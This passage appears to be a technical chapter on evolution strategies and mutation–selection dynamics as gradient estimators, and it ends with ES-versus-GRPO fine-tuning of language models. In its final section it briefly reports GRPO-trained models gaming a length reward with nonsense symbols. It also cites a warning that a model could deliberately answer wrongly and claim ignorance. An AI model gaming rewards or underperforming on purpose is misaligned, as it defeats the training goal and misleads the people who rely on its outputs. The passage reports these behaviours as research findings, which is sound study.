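The agreement is exact because the reward is quadratic. Averaging it over Gaussian perturbations lowers the curve by σ² everywhere without changing its slope. However, the first copy alone would give an estimate of −84.1 and the second +96.1, both far from 6. Subtracting the unperturbed reward of −9 from each copy's reward first gives 5.9 and 6.1, which is why step 3 matters so much in practice.

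If the reward is now 0 below *x* = 1 and 1 above it, the true gradient at *x* = 0 is zero, and a method that followed it would never move. With σ = 1, about 16% of the copies land beyond the jump and earn 1. Their perturbations average 1.53, and the other copies contribute nothing, so the smoothed gradient is 0.159 × 1.53, or about 0.24. Differentiating the smoothed reward directly gives the same number. The smoothed reward is the probability that a normal draw exceeds 1 − *x*, and its slope at *x* = 0 is the height of the normal curve at 1, which is 0.242.

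This works only if some of the altered copies land past the jump. With σ = 0.1, the jump is ten standard deviations away, and the smoothed gradient falls to about 10⁻²¹. The gradient is still positive in theory, but no population of practical size would contain a copy that gets the reward.

A fixed σ puts the copies farther from θ as the network grows, because the length of a perturbation is about σ times the square root of the number of parameters *d*. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) prove that as *d* grows, the smoothed gradient approaches the true one if σ shrinks faster than 1/√*d*. The proof assumes, among other things, that the return is smooth in a small region around θ. If σ shrinks more slowly, the gap between the two gradients grows without limit for some ordinary cubic functions, in proportion to σ²*d*.

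A network with a hundred times as many parameters needs noise with a standard deviation ten times smaller to keep the perturbations the same length. But if the noise is small enough for ES to recover the true gradient, the estimate also vanishes where that gradient is zero. When every copy falls in a region where the return is constant, the returns give ES no direction in which to change the parameters.

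### Noise in the parameters or in the actions

REINFORCE adds randomness to the actions, while ES adds it to the parameters. In the two examples above, the parameter *x* can also be treated as the action, so Gaussian noise on *x* changes both and the two methods compute the same estimate. The estimates differ once a network with many parameters takes many actions in an episode.

Salimans and colleagues compare the variance of the two estimates, assuming that both methods explore equally and that the return depends only weakly on any single action:

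$$\mathrm{Var}[g_{\mathrm{PG}}] \approx \mathrm{Var}[R]\;\mathrm{Var}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big], \qquad \mathrm{Var}[g_{\mathrm{ES}}] \approx \mathrm{Var}[R]\;\mathrm{Var}\big[\varepsilon/\sigma\big]$$

The policy-gradient expression contains a sum of *T* roughly uncorrelated terms, one per step, so its variance and the number of samples needed for a given accuracy both grow about linearly with the length of the episode. ES draws its noise once, before the episode begins, so the second factor in its variance does not depend on *T*.

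In a test of this on the Atari game Pong, the agent chose an action on every frame or on every second, third or fourth frame, depending on the run. Acting on every frame means making four times as many decisions per game as acting on every fourth. The learning curves were nearly the same, and each run converged after about 100 updates.

Policy-gradient methods can shorten the sum by crediting an action only with the rewards that follow it, discounting distant rewards, or training a critic. Discounting and critics reduce the variance but can bias the estimate when an action has effects much later. ES can do none of these because it uses only the total reward. This wastes information when rewards soon follow actions, but loses little when the only reward comes at the end.

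What ES pays for is the number of parameters. Suppose the return is linear near θ, with gradient *g*. After subtracting a baseline, one perturbation gives the estimate (*g*·ε)ε, whose expected squared length is (*d* + 2)‖*g*‖². The true gradient accounts for only ‖*g*‖² of this, and the rest is error. Averaging *n* perturbations leaves an error of

$$\frac{(d+1)\,\|g\|^2}{n}$$

With 100,000 parameters and 1,000 perturbations, the squared error is about 100 times the squared length of the gradient, so each step's component along the gradient is only about a tenth of the step's length. Training can still make progress because the errors point in random directions from round to round, while the components along the gradient add up.

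The number of random numbers needed per episode depends on whether noise is added to the actions or to the parameters. A robot with 6 motors that acts for 1,000 steps needs 6,000 if the noise is in the actions. If the noise is in the parameters, a network with 5,000 parameters needs 5,000, even if the episode is ten times longer.

A raw parameter count can overstate the difficulty, though. Salimans and colleagues give the example of a linear model whose inputs are all duplicated, which doubles the parameters without making the problem harder. ES then behaves exactly as before if the learning rate and the variance of the noise are both halved. Salimans and colleagues halve the standard deviation instead, which is slightly too much. The difficulty depends on how many directions in parameter space affect the return. In their Atari experiments, the larger of two networks did slightly better on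 average.

### Robots and Atari games in 2017

Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI tested ES on standard benchmarks. The first set used MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with tasks such as balancing a pole and making a two-legged figure walk. They compared ES with TRPO, a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update changes the policy. Both methods trained networks with two hidden layers of 64 units. They ran TRPO for 5 million time steps, then counted how many steps ES needed to make the same progress, averaging the ES learning curves over six seeds. In the table, a value below 1 means that ES needed less data than TRPO.

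| Task | 25% of TRPO's progress | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Hopper | 0.53 | 3.64 | 6.94 |
| Inverted double pendulum | 0.46 | 0.48 | 1.23 |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| Swimmer | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Walker2d | 0.41 | 5.69 | 7.88 |

ES was ahead of TRPO early on every task. It then fell far behind on the hopping and walking robots, and on Walker2d it needed about 38 million steps to match what TRPO achieved in 4.8 million. These are the two tasks the paper counts as hard, so the early lead may be weak evidence of how ES performs on harder problems.

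The Atari experiments trained agents with evolution strategies (ES) on 51 games from raw pixels and compared their scores with published results for A3C, a policy-gradient method with a critic. ES scored higher on 23 games and lower on 28. It used 1 billion frames per game, compared with 320 million for A3C, but about the same amount of computation, because it needs neither a critic nor backpropagation (the pass through the network that computes a gradient).

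Despite the near-even count, ES and A3C scored very differently on some games. ES scored 11,200 on Kangaroo, where A3C scored 106, but only 9.5 on Breakout, where A3C scored 552. *Back to Basics* (2018) also found mixed results with a more basic version of ES, which learned to exploit the environment in some Atari games and got stuck in poor local optima in others.

The strongest result was training speed. A simulated humanoid learned to walk in about 11 hours on a machine with 18 cores and in 10 minutes on 1,440 cores, so 80 times as many cores made training about 66 times faster. ES was fast because it could collect experience on many machines at once with almost no communication between them, not because it needed less experience to learn.

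The humanoids also learned a wide variety of gaits, including walking sideways and backwards, which the researchers never observed with TRPO. This suggests that parameter noise explores differently from action noise. A copy with altered parameters behaves consistently, so it can try an odd gait for a whole episode.

ES needs a network whose behaviour varies when its parameters change, and this was not always the case. On some Atari games, randomly altered networks tended to take the same action whatever was on the screen, which left few differences in return to select from. The researchers addressed this with virtual batch normalisation, which rescales the network's internal signals using a fixed set of reference inputs and makes an untrained network more sensitive to small changes in the image. For a similar reason, they restricted each motor to ten levels on the hopping and swimming tasks.

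### Simulated control since then

Much of the later work reduces the computation each round needs. Sarkar and colleagues build each perturbation of a weight matrix from two thin matrices. For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, the smallest version needs 512 random numbers instead of 65,536, and a graphics processor can evaluate many copies together. The sum of many such perturbations can still change the network in any direction. Sarkar and colleagues compared this method with the 2017 algorithm on 16 simulated environments, with ten seeds each and separately tuned settings. The new method did better on seven, about as well on seven and worse on two, so it seems to lose little performance in control tasks. It is mainly meant to make ES practical for language models, where the population reached more than a million.

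Augmented random search is a simpler method that extends a very basic random search. *SMC-ES* (2026), a paper on synthesizing formally verified control policies, describes it as competitive with standard deep reinforcement learning. *Efficient On-policy Visual-RL via Stochastic Decoupled Policy Gradient* (2026) applies the evolutionary update to actions instead of parameters, for robots controlled from camera images. It also notes that evolution strategies are widely used in model predictive control, where a controller uses a model of the system to search for good actions.

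Direct comparisons with gradient methods have given mixed results. *Evolution Strategies for Deep RL pretraining* (Martínez, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared ES and PPO on three simulated robots. PPO learned HalfCheetah about 20 times faster. On Hopper and Walker2d, PPO never converged, while ES solved Hopper slowly and Walker2d only partly, with less variation between seeds. But TRPO, a close relative of PPO, had learned both tasks in the 2017 comparison, so PPO's failure may be due to the settings used here rather than the method.

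Breakout was as hard for ES as it had been in 2017. From pixels, a Q-learning network scored about 30 points and ES about 1.5. Giving ES the game's 128 bytes of memory instead of the image raised its score only to about 4, so the size of the image network cannot fully explain the gap. Martínez and colleagues also tried training with ES first and then switching to a gradient method. This helped on the simple game Flappy Bird but not on the harder tasks.

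ES looks better when the task keeps changing. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution*, Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues (2026) ran sequences of twenty tasks in which they shifted the observations, altered the physics or reversed the actions. They compared ES and a genetic algorithm with PPO, three PPO variants designed for changing tasks, and a population of PPO learners. They scored each method by its return at the end of training on each task, minus what it later lost on that task. A method won a setting only if it scored significantly higher than every method in the other family, evolutionary or gradient-based. ES won 8 of 18 settings, and no gradient-based method won any.

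ES fell short on HalfCheetah and on versions of two control problems, Acrobot and MountainCar, in which the actions were reversed. In the reversed tasks, the altered copies all earned nearly the same return after the switch, so the weighted average gave almost no direction for the update, and ES learned only one of the two action orderings.

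## When mutation and selection amount to gradient descent

Evolution strategies estimate a gradient by averaging over many altered copies. A simpler procedure makes one altered copy at a time and either replaces the parent with it or discards it. This procedure never calculates a gradient or a weighted average, but if the mutations are small enough, the parent's parameters still drift along the gradient, with a lot of random movement added.

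### One parent and one mutant

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2021), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved this for an acceptance rule from physics. They work with a loss, *U*, a number that training tries to lower. For the forager, the loss would be minus the return. In each generation, the program adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every parameter and calculates the change in loss, Δ*U*. It accepts the mutant with probability

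$$\min\big(1,\; e^{-\beta\,\Delta U}\big)$$

A mutant that is no worse than its parent always replaces it. A worse mutant sometimes replaces its parent, with a probability that falls the worse it is. The parameter β sets how quickly that probability falls. Physicists call this the Metropolis rule and have used it to simulate particles since the 1950s.

To see where the gradient comes from, pair each mutation with its mirror image. If a small mutation lowers the loss by δ, the opposite mutation raises it by about δ. The program always accepts the helpful one and accepts the harmful one with probability *e*^(−βδ), which is roughly 1 − βδ. If it accepted both every time, the two would cancel. The small shortfall βδ leaves a net move in the helpful direction, and this move is larger for mutations that line up with the gradient. Movement across the gradient averages to zero. The average over all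 Gaussian mutations is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta\theta] \approx -\frac{\beta\sigma^2}{2}\,\nabla U(\theta)$$

This is gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2. In every generation, each parameter also takes a random step with variance σ², independent of the other parameters and of earlier generations.

The noise affects where training ends up. Gradient descent stops at the bottom of whichever valley it started in. Under the Metropolis rule, the parameters keep moving, and over a long enough run they visit each setting in proportion to *e*^(−β*U*). The time spent in a valley therefore depends on its width as well as its depth. If two valleys have the same depth and shape but one is twice as wide along each of ten parameters, the run eventually spends about a thousand times as long in the wider one.

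### Accepting only improvements

If β is infinite, the program rejects every mutant that raises the loss. Whitelam and colleagues show that the average step then becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta\theta] \approx -\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{\nabla U(\theta)}{\|\nabla U(\theta)\|}$$

The step is still in the direction of the gradient, but its length no longer depends on how steep the slope is, because the program accepts a tiny improvement as readily as a large one. The variance of the noise halves, since about half of all small mutations are rejected. Whitelam and colleagues call this clipped gradient descent. "Normalised" would be a better word, because clipping usually only shortens long gradients, while this rule also lengthens short ones.

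The table compares the two rules when reward rises by 2 for each unit of a single parameter, with β set to 1 in the Metropolis rule.

| Mutation size σ | Step predicted by βσ²/2 | Actual average step, Metropolis rule | Average step, improvements only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.000098 | 0.0040 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0086 | 0.040 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 100 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The gradient formula is accurate to 2% for the smallest mutations but gives a value three times too large when σ = 1. At σ = 10, nearly every harmful mutation lowers the reward so much that the program rejects it, and the two rules become the same. Mutations therefore count as small when a typical one changes the loss by much less than 1/β.

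### Simulations with finite mutations

Whitelam and colleagues tested the result by training networks to reproduce a sine curve. The smallest network had 90 parameters. The program accepted only mutations that improved the fit. The mutations had a standard deviation of about 2.5 millionths, roughly 1/4,000 of the typical starting weight. Ten mutations corresponded to one step of gradient descent, so a full run took about ten million mutations. Individual runs fluctuated around the gradient-descent path, and the average of 1,000 runs followed it closely, apart from some discrepancy in the largest weights.

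For a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters, the average of 100 runs was also essentially the network that gradient descent produced. The two stopped matching as the mutations grew. Whitelam and colleagues describe a range of mutation sizes at which the network still learns but no longer follows the gradient, and a range of larger sizes at which learning takes impractically long.

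With β at 1,000 instead of infinity, single runs looked little like gradient descent. Only the average of 1,000 runs matched it, and less precisely than before. Smaller mutations would not have brought the single runs closer, because under the Metropolis rule the average step and the variance of the noise both scale with σ², so progress shrinks in the same proportion as the variance. If the program accepts only improvements, the average step scales with σ and the variance with σ², so smaller mutations do bring each run closer to the gradient path.

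An average over runs can also be misleading. If half the runs end in one valley and half in another, the average network may lie on the ridge between them, where no run has been. The proof concerns the average next step from a given set of parameters, which matches the average of whole runs only while the runs stay close together.

The tests and the proof both use an exact loss, but an agent's return usually depends partly on luck. Suppose the program reruns both parent and mutant in every generation, and luck gives the difference between their returns a standard deviation of 1. A mutant that is truly better by 0.1 then wins only 54% of the time. Under the strict rule, the chance of accepting a mutant now rises gradually with its true advantage, which makes the average step proportional to the gradient again. But if the program stores the parent's score instead of measuring it again, one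 lucky episode can block better mutants for a long time.

### The assumptions behind the general result

The Metropolis rule is not essential. *Genes did misalignment first*, an essay comparing evolution with machine learning, cites a set of conditions that Oliver Sourbut wrote up for natural selection to match gradient descent. In this model, a parent leaves one perfect clone and one mutant, and one of the two becomes the next parent. A mutant's chance of winning depends only on its fitness advantage and never falls as the advantage grows. There are six further assumptions:

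- Fitness is a fixed function of the genome.
- The genome is a list of continuous numbers of fixed length.
- Mutations are equally likely in every direction.
- Mutations are vanishingly small.
- The population is only ever one or two individuals.
- Individuals don't exchange genes.

The proof again pairs mutations, this time by reflecting each one across the line of the gradient. Both members of a pair change fitness equally, so both are equally likely to win, and their sideways movements cancel. Along the gradient, a mutation that climbs wins more often than one that descends, so the average step points uphill. (The chance of winning does have to rise for small advantages. If selection ignored small differences altogether, small mutations would produce only a random walk.)

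For example, suppose the fitness gradient is (2, 0), every mutation has length 0.1 in a random direction, and the mutant wins with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−Δ*f*)), where Δ*f* is its fitness advantage. A mutation straight up the gradient gains 0.2 and wins 55% of the time. The opposite mutation wins 45% of the time, and a sideways one 50%. For a mutation at an angle φ to the gradient, the chance is close to ½ + 0.05 cos φ, so the average steps are

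$$\mathbb{E}\big[0.1\cos\varphi\,(\tfrac12 + 0.05\cos\varphi)\big] = 0.0025, \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[0.1\sin\varphi\,(\tfrac12 + 0.05\cos\varphi)\big] = 0$$

The random part of each step has a standard deviation of about 0.05 in each direction, 20 times the average step. Progress grows in proportion to the number of generations, while the noise grows with the square root of that number, so progress overtakes noise only after about 400 generations. By then both equal 1 unit, or ten mutation lengths, and the calculation holds only if the gradient stays nearly constant over that distance.

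With mutations a tenth as long, a lineage would need 40,000 generations before its progress exceeded its noise, and it would again have travelled 1 unit by then. Stronger selection or averaging does help. If 100 independent lineages are averaged, the average's progress exceeds its noise after 4 generations.

### How close the match is to stochastic gradient descent

*Genes did misalignment first* says that under Sourbut's conditions, "the same inputs will lead to the same outputs under both algorithms". This is too strong, because the proof shows only that the average step follows the gradient. In the example above, two lineages that start from the same point typically end up about 1.4 units apart in each direction after 400 generations.

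The noise in evolution also differs from the noise in stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples. Suppose two parameters have an average gradient of zero, but each example pushes either both up or both down. Training on batches then always moves the two together, while random mutations move them independently. A changing environment could restore some of this correlation by favouring the same pairs of changes for a while. Each environment would have to last many generations, though, because random mutation changes the parameters much more than selection does in a single generation.

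Another objection is that the learning rate in this model can depend on the gradient, while plain gradient descent has a constant one. This is true if the program accepts only improvements, or if mutations are large. But if the chance of winning rises smoothly through 50%, as in the logistic example, the average step for small mutations is proportional to the gradient, with a constant learning rate of one eighth of the squared mutation length. Where the rate does vary, a defender of the comparison can point out that many practical optimizers also rescale their steps. The variation may not matter for a broad analogy, but it does matter for an estimate of training time.

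The model is also biologically odd. Selection usually means leaving more or fewer descendants than average, but here exactly one individual survives each contest. The model extends to a larger population if mutations are rare enough that each spreads to everyone or dies out before the next arises. A mutation's chance of spreading through the population then replaces the chance of winning a contest. *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* (2023) starts from a population-genetic model of this kind, the Gillespie–Orr model. According to *Direct From Darwin* (2026), which derives optimizers from evolutionary theory, the resulting algorithms have stochastic gradient descent as a strict limit.

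Perhaps the strongest objection is that the result was almost inevitable. Mutations favour no direction, and when they are tiny, selection depends only on the slope of fitness. The gradient is then the only direction in the problem, so any rule that favours fitter mutants must follow it on average. This makes the theorem hard to doubt, but it also means that very different procedures satisfy it.

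*Beyond Backpropagation* (2026) reaches the same limit for networks trained by mutation and concludes that backpropagation is a special form of mutation and selection. This ignores a large difference in computational efficiency. Backpropagation calculates the slope for every parameter in one backward pass, while a mutation trial yields one decision to accept or reject. In the network with 7,489 parameters, one trial moves the parameters along the gradient by an average of less than 0.5% of the mutation's length, even under the rule that accepts only improvements.

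*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) likewise classes stochastic gradient descent as selection acting on parameters, but notes the objection that the gradient biases the variation. That bias accounts for most of the improvement. Gradient descent proposes a single change that already points downhill and rejects no variants, so it is selection only in a loose sense.

### Relaxing the assumptions

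A large mutation can cross a fitness valley that a gradient method would never enter. Suppose a parent sits on a peak with fitness 1, and a higher peak with fitness 4 lies 3 units away across flat ground with fitness 0. The gradient at the parent is zero, but a mutant that happens to land on the higher peak beats the parent in a logistic contest 95% of the time. *Beyond Backpropagation* counts this as an advantage of mutation over gradients.

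The chance of landing somewhere better shrinks quickly as the number of parameters grows. In a network with 10,000 parameters at distance 1 from the optimum, where the loss is half the squared distance, about 31% of mutants are improvements if σ is 0.0001. If σ is 0.001, only about one mutant in 3.5 million is an improvement, because the random changes to all the other parameters raise the loss so much. Long jumps are therefore most useful when there are few parameters or when many different mutations lead to a better region.

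If mutations are larger in some directions than in others, the average step still goes uphill but no longer follows the gradient. Whitelam and colleagues show that under the Metropolis rule each parameter gets its own learning rate, βσᵢ²/2, so a parameter that never mutates stays fixed however steep its slope. If the gradient is (1, 1) and mutations are three times as large in the first parameter as in the second, the average step goes nine times as far in the first.

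Mutations that are biased in one direction are more disruptive. In the example with a gradient of (2, 0), suppose mutations move 0.01 units downhill on average, a tenth of their length. The parent loses about half of all contests, so this bias contributes −0.005 per generation, twice what selection contributes in the other direction. Fitness then falls on average even though selection favours every improvement.

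*Theory of collective learning in populations of adaptive agents* (Jung, Asnacios and colleagues, 2026) models agents, such as small robots, that meet in pairs and compare rewards. The one with the higher reward is more likely to become the teacher, and the other copies the teacher's policy. The probability has the form ½(1 + tanh *x*), the logistic function of 2*x*. This is the same contest as before, but between any two members of a varied population. If reward changes linearly with the policy and the differences are small, the average policy moves at a rate proportional to the slope times the variance of the policies. A population of identical agents would learn nothing from copying, so Jung and colleagues include random mutations to keep some variety.

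*Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (2026) follows the whole distribution of variants instead of its average. When mutation and selection are both slow, the distribution obeys the replicator equation plus a diffusion term for mutation. Equations of this type with an extra drift term are gradient flows, but of a distribution rather than a single network. The average network may follow a different path, especially if the distribution is wide.

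Without recombination, two helpful mutations that arise in different individuals compete, and only one lineage can win. If individuals exchange genes freely, both mutations can spread. The effects of tiny mutations on fitness add up, so each mutation spreads or dies out according to its own effect, and the sum of those that spread still follows the gradient on average. This no longer holds for larger mutations that interact. If each of two mutations lowers fitness by 1 alone but the pair raises it by 3, selection favours the pair but recombination keeps separating it.

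**Separate species.** The recombination argument holds only if genes eventually mix throughout the population. If the population splits around a valley and the two halves stop exchanging genes, each half can climb its own peak. The average genome might stay in the valley even though no individual is there. Such a population looks more like separate gradient runs than a single one.

If a variant's fitness depends on which other variants are present, each change in the population also changes the gradient, so the population is not climbing a fixed fitness surface.

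### The Price equation

The Price equation, named after the geneticist George Price, needs none of these assumptions. It describes the change in any average between two populations. Let *q*ᵢ be the share of type *i* in the old population, and *q*ᵢ′ the share of the new population that descends from it. The ratio *w*ᵢ = *q*ᵢ′/*q*ᵢ is the type's relative fitness, which averages 1. If *z*ᵢ is some property of the type, such as the reward it earns, the change in the average is

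$$\Delta\bar z = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z) + \mathbb{E}(w\,\Delta z)$$

The covariance measures how strongly fitness and the property vary together, which captures the effect of copying some types more than others. The last term captures changes between parents and their descendants, such as mutations. Frank (2017), in *Universal expressions of population change by the Price equation*, derives the equation by rearranging the definition of a change in an average, much like the product rule in calculus.

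The equation reproduces the replicator step for the forager with route probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 1, 2 and 4. Let *z* be 1 for a forager on route C and 0 for any other, so that the average of *z* is the share of route C. The covariance between reward and *z* is the average of their product minus the product of their averages:

$$0.2 \times 4 - 1.9 \times 0.2 = 0.42$$

This is the replicator rate for route C. The covariance for any route *i* is *p*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ − *r̄*), which gives −0.45 for A and +0.03 for B. Under proportional copying, relative fitness is the reward divided by the average reward of 1.9, so C's share increases by 0.42/1.9, or 0.22.

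If *z* is the reward, its covariance with relative fitness is the variance of reward divided by the average reward, 1.29/1.9 or 0.68. Without mutation, the average reward therefore rises from 1.9 to 2.58. If 10% of the new copies of route-C foragers mutate and take route A, the average rises only to 2.45. Route C supplies 42% of the new generation and each mutation lowers the reward by 3 units, so the last term is −0.13.

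The equation defines fitness as *q*ᵢ′/*q*ᵢ, so it also holds when success has nothing to do with merit. If a programming error doubled the number of route-A foragers, they would have high fitness by this definition, and the equation would describe the change correctly.

### A law of force, metric and bias

Eight years later, Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, extended this reasoning to learning algorithms. The proposed law is

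$$\Delta\theta = \mathbf{M}\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b} + \xi$$

The force **f** is usually the slope of performance. The metric **M** is a matrix that stretches or shrinks the step in different directions. The bias **b** covers other systematic changes, such as momentum, which carries past movement into the next step. The last term, ξ, is noise with an average of zero.

Frank derives this law from the Price equation by fitting a straight line that predicts fitness from the parameters. The covariance term becomes the parameters' covariance matrix times the slopes of the fitted line. Evolutionary biologists call this product the Lande equation. As the population narrows to a single point, the fitted slopes approach the gradient.

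Algorithms then differ mainly in **M** and **b**. Gradient descent uses the same step size in every direction, and Newton's method uses the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, to take shorter steps where performance curves sharply. Adam, a widely used optimizer for neural networks, estimates a step size for each parameter from past gradients and adds momentum. CMA-ES learns the covariance matrix of its mutations. *Direct From Darwin* makes a similar comparison and points out that the Gillespie–Orr algorithms can't produce methods like Adam or Newton's because they don't track how the population's covariance evolves.

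The law covers all these methods but would also cover almost anything else. A program that adds 1 to every parameter fits with **b** = 1 and no force, and a random walk fits with noise alone. For the forager's share of route C, the fitted slope is the covariance of 0.22 divided by the variance of 0.16, so multiplying the slope by the variance gives back the 0.22. Frank accepts this, writing that the law is "not an empirical hypothesis" and that it is valuable because it unifies separate fields.

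Predictions are possible when **M** and **f** can be measured before the update. In the example of lopsided mutations, we could use the mutation sizes and the fitness gradient to predict a step nine times as long in one direction. But that prediction relied on small mutations and a known selection rule, which the law doesn't provide. The law also restricts the outcome if **M** is positive definite, meaning that **Mf** never points against the force **f**. **Mf** then can't lower performance to first order, although bias and noise still can.

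Predicting several generations ahead requires even more information, because the covariance gives only the next generation's average reward. The foragers have an average reward of 1.9 units and a variance of 1.29. A population split evenly between routes that yield 0.76 and 3.04 units has the same average and variance, so proportional copying also raises its average to 2.58 in the next generation. But the second population can never average more than 3.04 units, while the foragers' average keeps rising toward 4.

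Frank's comparison between natural selection and Newton's method faces a related problem. Both multiply a slope by a matrix, but in natural selection the matrix describes the population's existing variation, while in Newton's method it comes from the curvature of performance. If a population has settled under the Metropolis rule, its covariance matrix near a peak equals the inverse curvature divided by β, but a population recently descended from a few founders may vary in quite different directions. Frank also notes that strong selection uses up variation in the directions where it acts, which slows further progress there until mutation restores it. CMA-ES avoids this by maintaining the necessary variation.

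## Evolution strategies compared with policy gradients on language models

A language model is a policy that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Fine-tuning it by reward works much like training the forager. The model answers a prompt, a program scores the answer, and training adjusts the parameters. Since 2025, researchers have trained the same language models with both evolution strategies (ES) and policy gradients. Both methods estimate a gradient of reward, and in these experiments they often reach similar accuracy, but with very different parameters and sometimes with different side effects.

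Most of the comparisons use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) as the policy-gradient method. GRPO samples several answers to each prompt and turns their rewards into z-scores by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. For every token in an answer, it multiplies the gradient of the token's log-probability by the answer's z-score. It also limits how much one batch can change a token's probability.

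ES compares altered copies of the model rather than comparing answers. It uses the update formula given earlier, except that each copy is weighted by the z-score of its average reward on a shared set of prompts. *N* is now the number of copies, and the learning rate α includes the factor 1/σ.

### Thirty copies of a billion-parameter model

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) applied ES to all the parameters of seven language models, the largest with 8 billion, using 30 perturbed copies per step. The number of parameters had seemed to rule this out. By the earlier error formula, 30 perturbations of a model with 4 billion parameters give a gradient estimate whose squared error is about 130 million times the squared length of the gradient. Their program regenerates the noise from random seeds one layer at a time, so training needs little more memory than running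 the model. Each copy always outputs its most probable next token, so differences in reward come only from the parameters.

The main task was Countdown, in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, as in 25 × 4 − 3 = 97. The table shows the percentage of problems that each of five of the models solved.

| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO, 30 answers per prompt | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
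| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 52.8 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 | 16.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

Across all seven models, ES gained an average of 36 points, compared with 21 for GRPO and 18 for PPO. All the methods evaluated the same number of training samples. Qiu and colleagues used the same ES settings for every model but tuned the other methods separately for each one.

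Later comparisons have not reproduced such a large lead. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters and found ES within 3 to 4 points of GRPO. The size of the original lead may therefore depend as much on the GRPO runs as on ES.

A second experiment rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for giving answers close in length to the shortest correct one. GRPO sometimes learned to output a few nonsense symbols when the penalty for moving away from the original model was absent or weak, and only a stronger penalty prevented this. ES never did this and needed no penalty. Its final reward also varied less across four runs, with a standard deviation of 0.004 or 0.008 compared with 0.038 to 0.062 for GRPO. Qiu and colleagues suggest that such tricks are harder for ES to learn because it maximises the average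 reward across many perturbed copies of a model, and models close in parameter space to one that uses a trick usually score badly.

This is plausible, but one task can't show that ES resists reward hacking in general. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, used ES to train models to predict whether they could answer a question. They warn that a model rewarded only for accurate predictions could learn to answer wrongly on purpose and say that it doesn't know, so their reward also counts correct answers.

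It is still surprising that 30 copies are enough. Qiu and colleagues point to evidence that fine-tuning a language model depends on relatively few directions in parameter space. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that larger models need fewer copies. Reducing the population from 64 to 16 lowered the training reward by 0.035 for a model with 0.5 billion parameters, but only by 0.003 for one with 3 billion. But the larger model already scored about 0.9 out of 1, which left less room for a difference.

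### Similar accuracy from very different updates

The most detailed comparison is *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* by Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026). They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on Countdown, mathematics, chemistry questions and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, with 200 training prompts per task. ES used 30 copies of the model, and GRPO sampled 8 answers per prompt. The table shows accuracy in percent when the model was trained on each task separately.

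| Task | Before training | GRPO | ES, 100 steps | ES, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.5 | 74.5 | 75.1 | 78.6 |
| Mathematics | 61.8 | 68.8 | 72.4 | 74.0 |
| Chemistry | 63.4 | 74.9 | 68.1 | 76.5 |
| BoolQ | 83.7 | 86.6 | 87.2 | 88.1 |

ES had the highest accuracy on every task after 300 steps, but Hoy and colleagues estimate that it used 11 times as much computation as GRPO in these runs and 3.7 times as much in the 100-step runs. Small differences in the table are weak evidence because scores varied between runs. Over three random seeds, Countdown accuracy averaged 74.5% for ES and 69.2% for GRPO, and GRPO's accuracy varied much more. The untrained model's average score in mathematics was 61.4% in one set of runs and 66.2% in the other.

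Hoy and colleagues then trained the model on the four tasks in sequence, with 100 ES steps per task, and measured how far its parameters had moved from their original values. This distance is the square root of the sum of the squared parameter changes.

| After training on | ES distance | GRPO distance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 87.28 | 1.00 | 87 |
| Mathematics | 122.76 | 1.15 | 107 |
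| Chemistry | 149.99 | 1.65 | 91 |
| BoolQ | 173.00 | 1.84 | 94 |

GRPO left about 88% of the parameters within 0.00001 of their starting values, compared with less than 4% for ES. The two updates were also almost perpendicular.

To test whether the two methods had found separate solutions, Hoy and colleagues blended the trained models, taking a quarter, half or three quarters of each parameter's value from one model and the rest from the other. The blends would score badly if poor parameter settings lay between the two solutions. But the blends' accuracy stayed close to or above a straight line between the two models' scores, so no loss barrier lies between the models.

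### A random walk through four billion parameters

Hoy and colleagues explain the long ES update as a random walk. Suppose a parameter has no effect on the reward. Its perturbations are then unrelated to the z-scores, but ES still moves it by their weighted average, which is zero only on average over many steps. With 30 copies, this average has a standard deviation of α/√30. Steps from different rounds are independent, so their variances add up. For *d* such parameters and *T* steps, the expected squared distance is

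$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\theta_T-\theta_0\|^2 = \frac{\alpha^2\,T\,d}{N}$$

In the experiment, α was 0.00075 and *d* was 4.02 billion. One step moves a typical parameter by 0.00014, and 100 steps move it ten times as far, by 0.0014. Multiplying this by the square root of 4.02 billion gives a distance of 86.8, compared with the measured 87.28. For 200, 300 and 400 steps, the formula gives 122.8, 150.4 and 173.7, which are also close to the values in the table.

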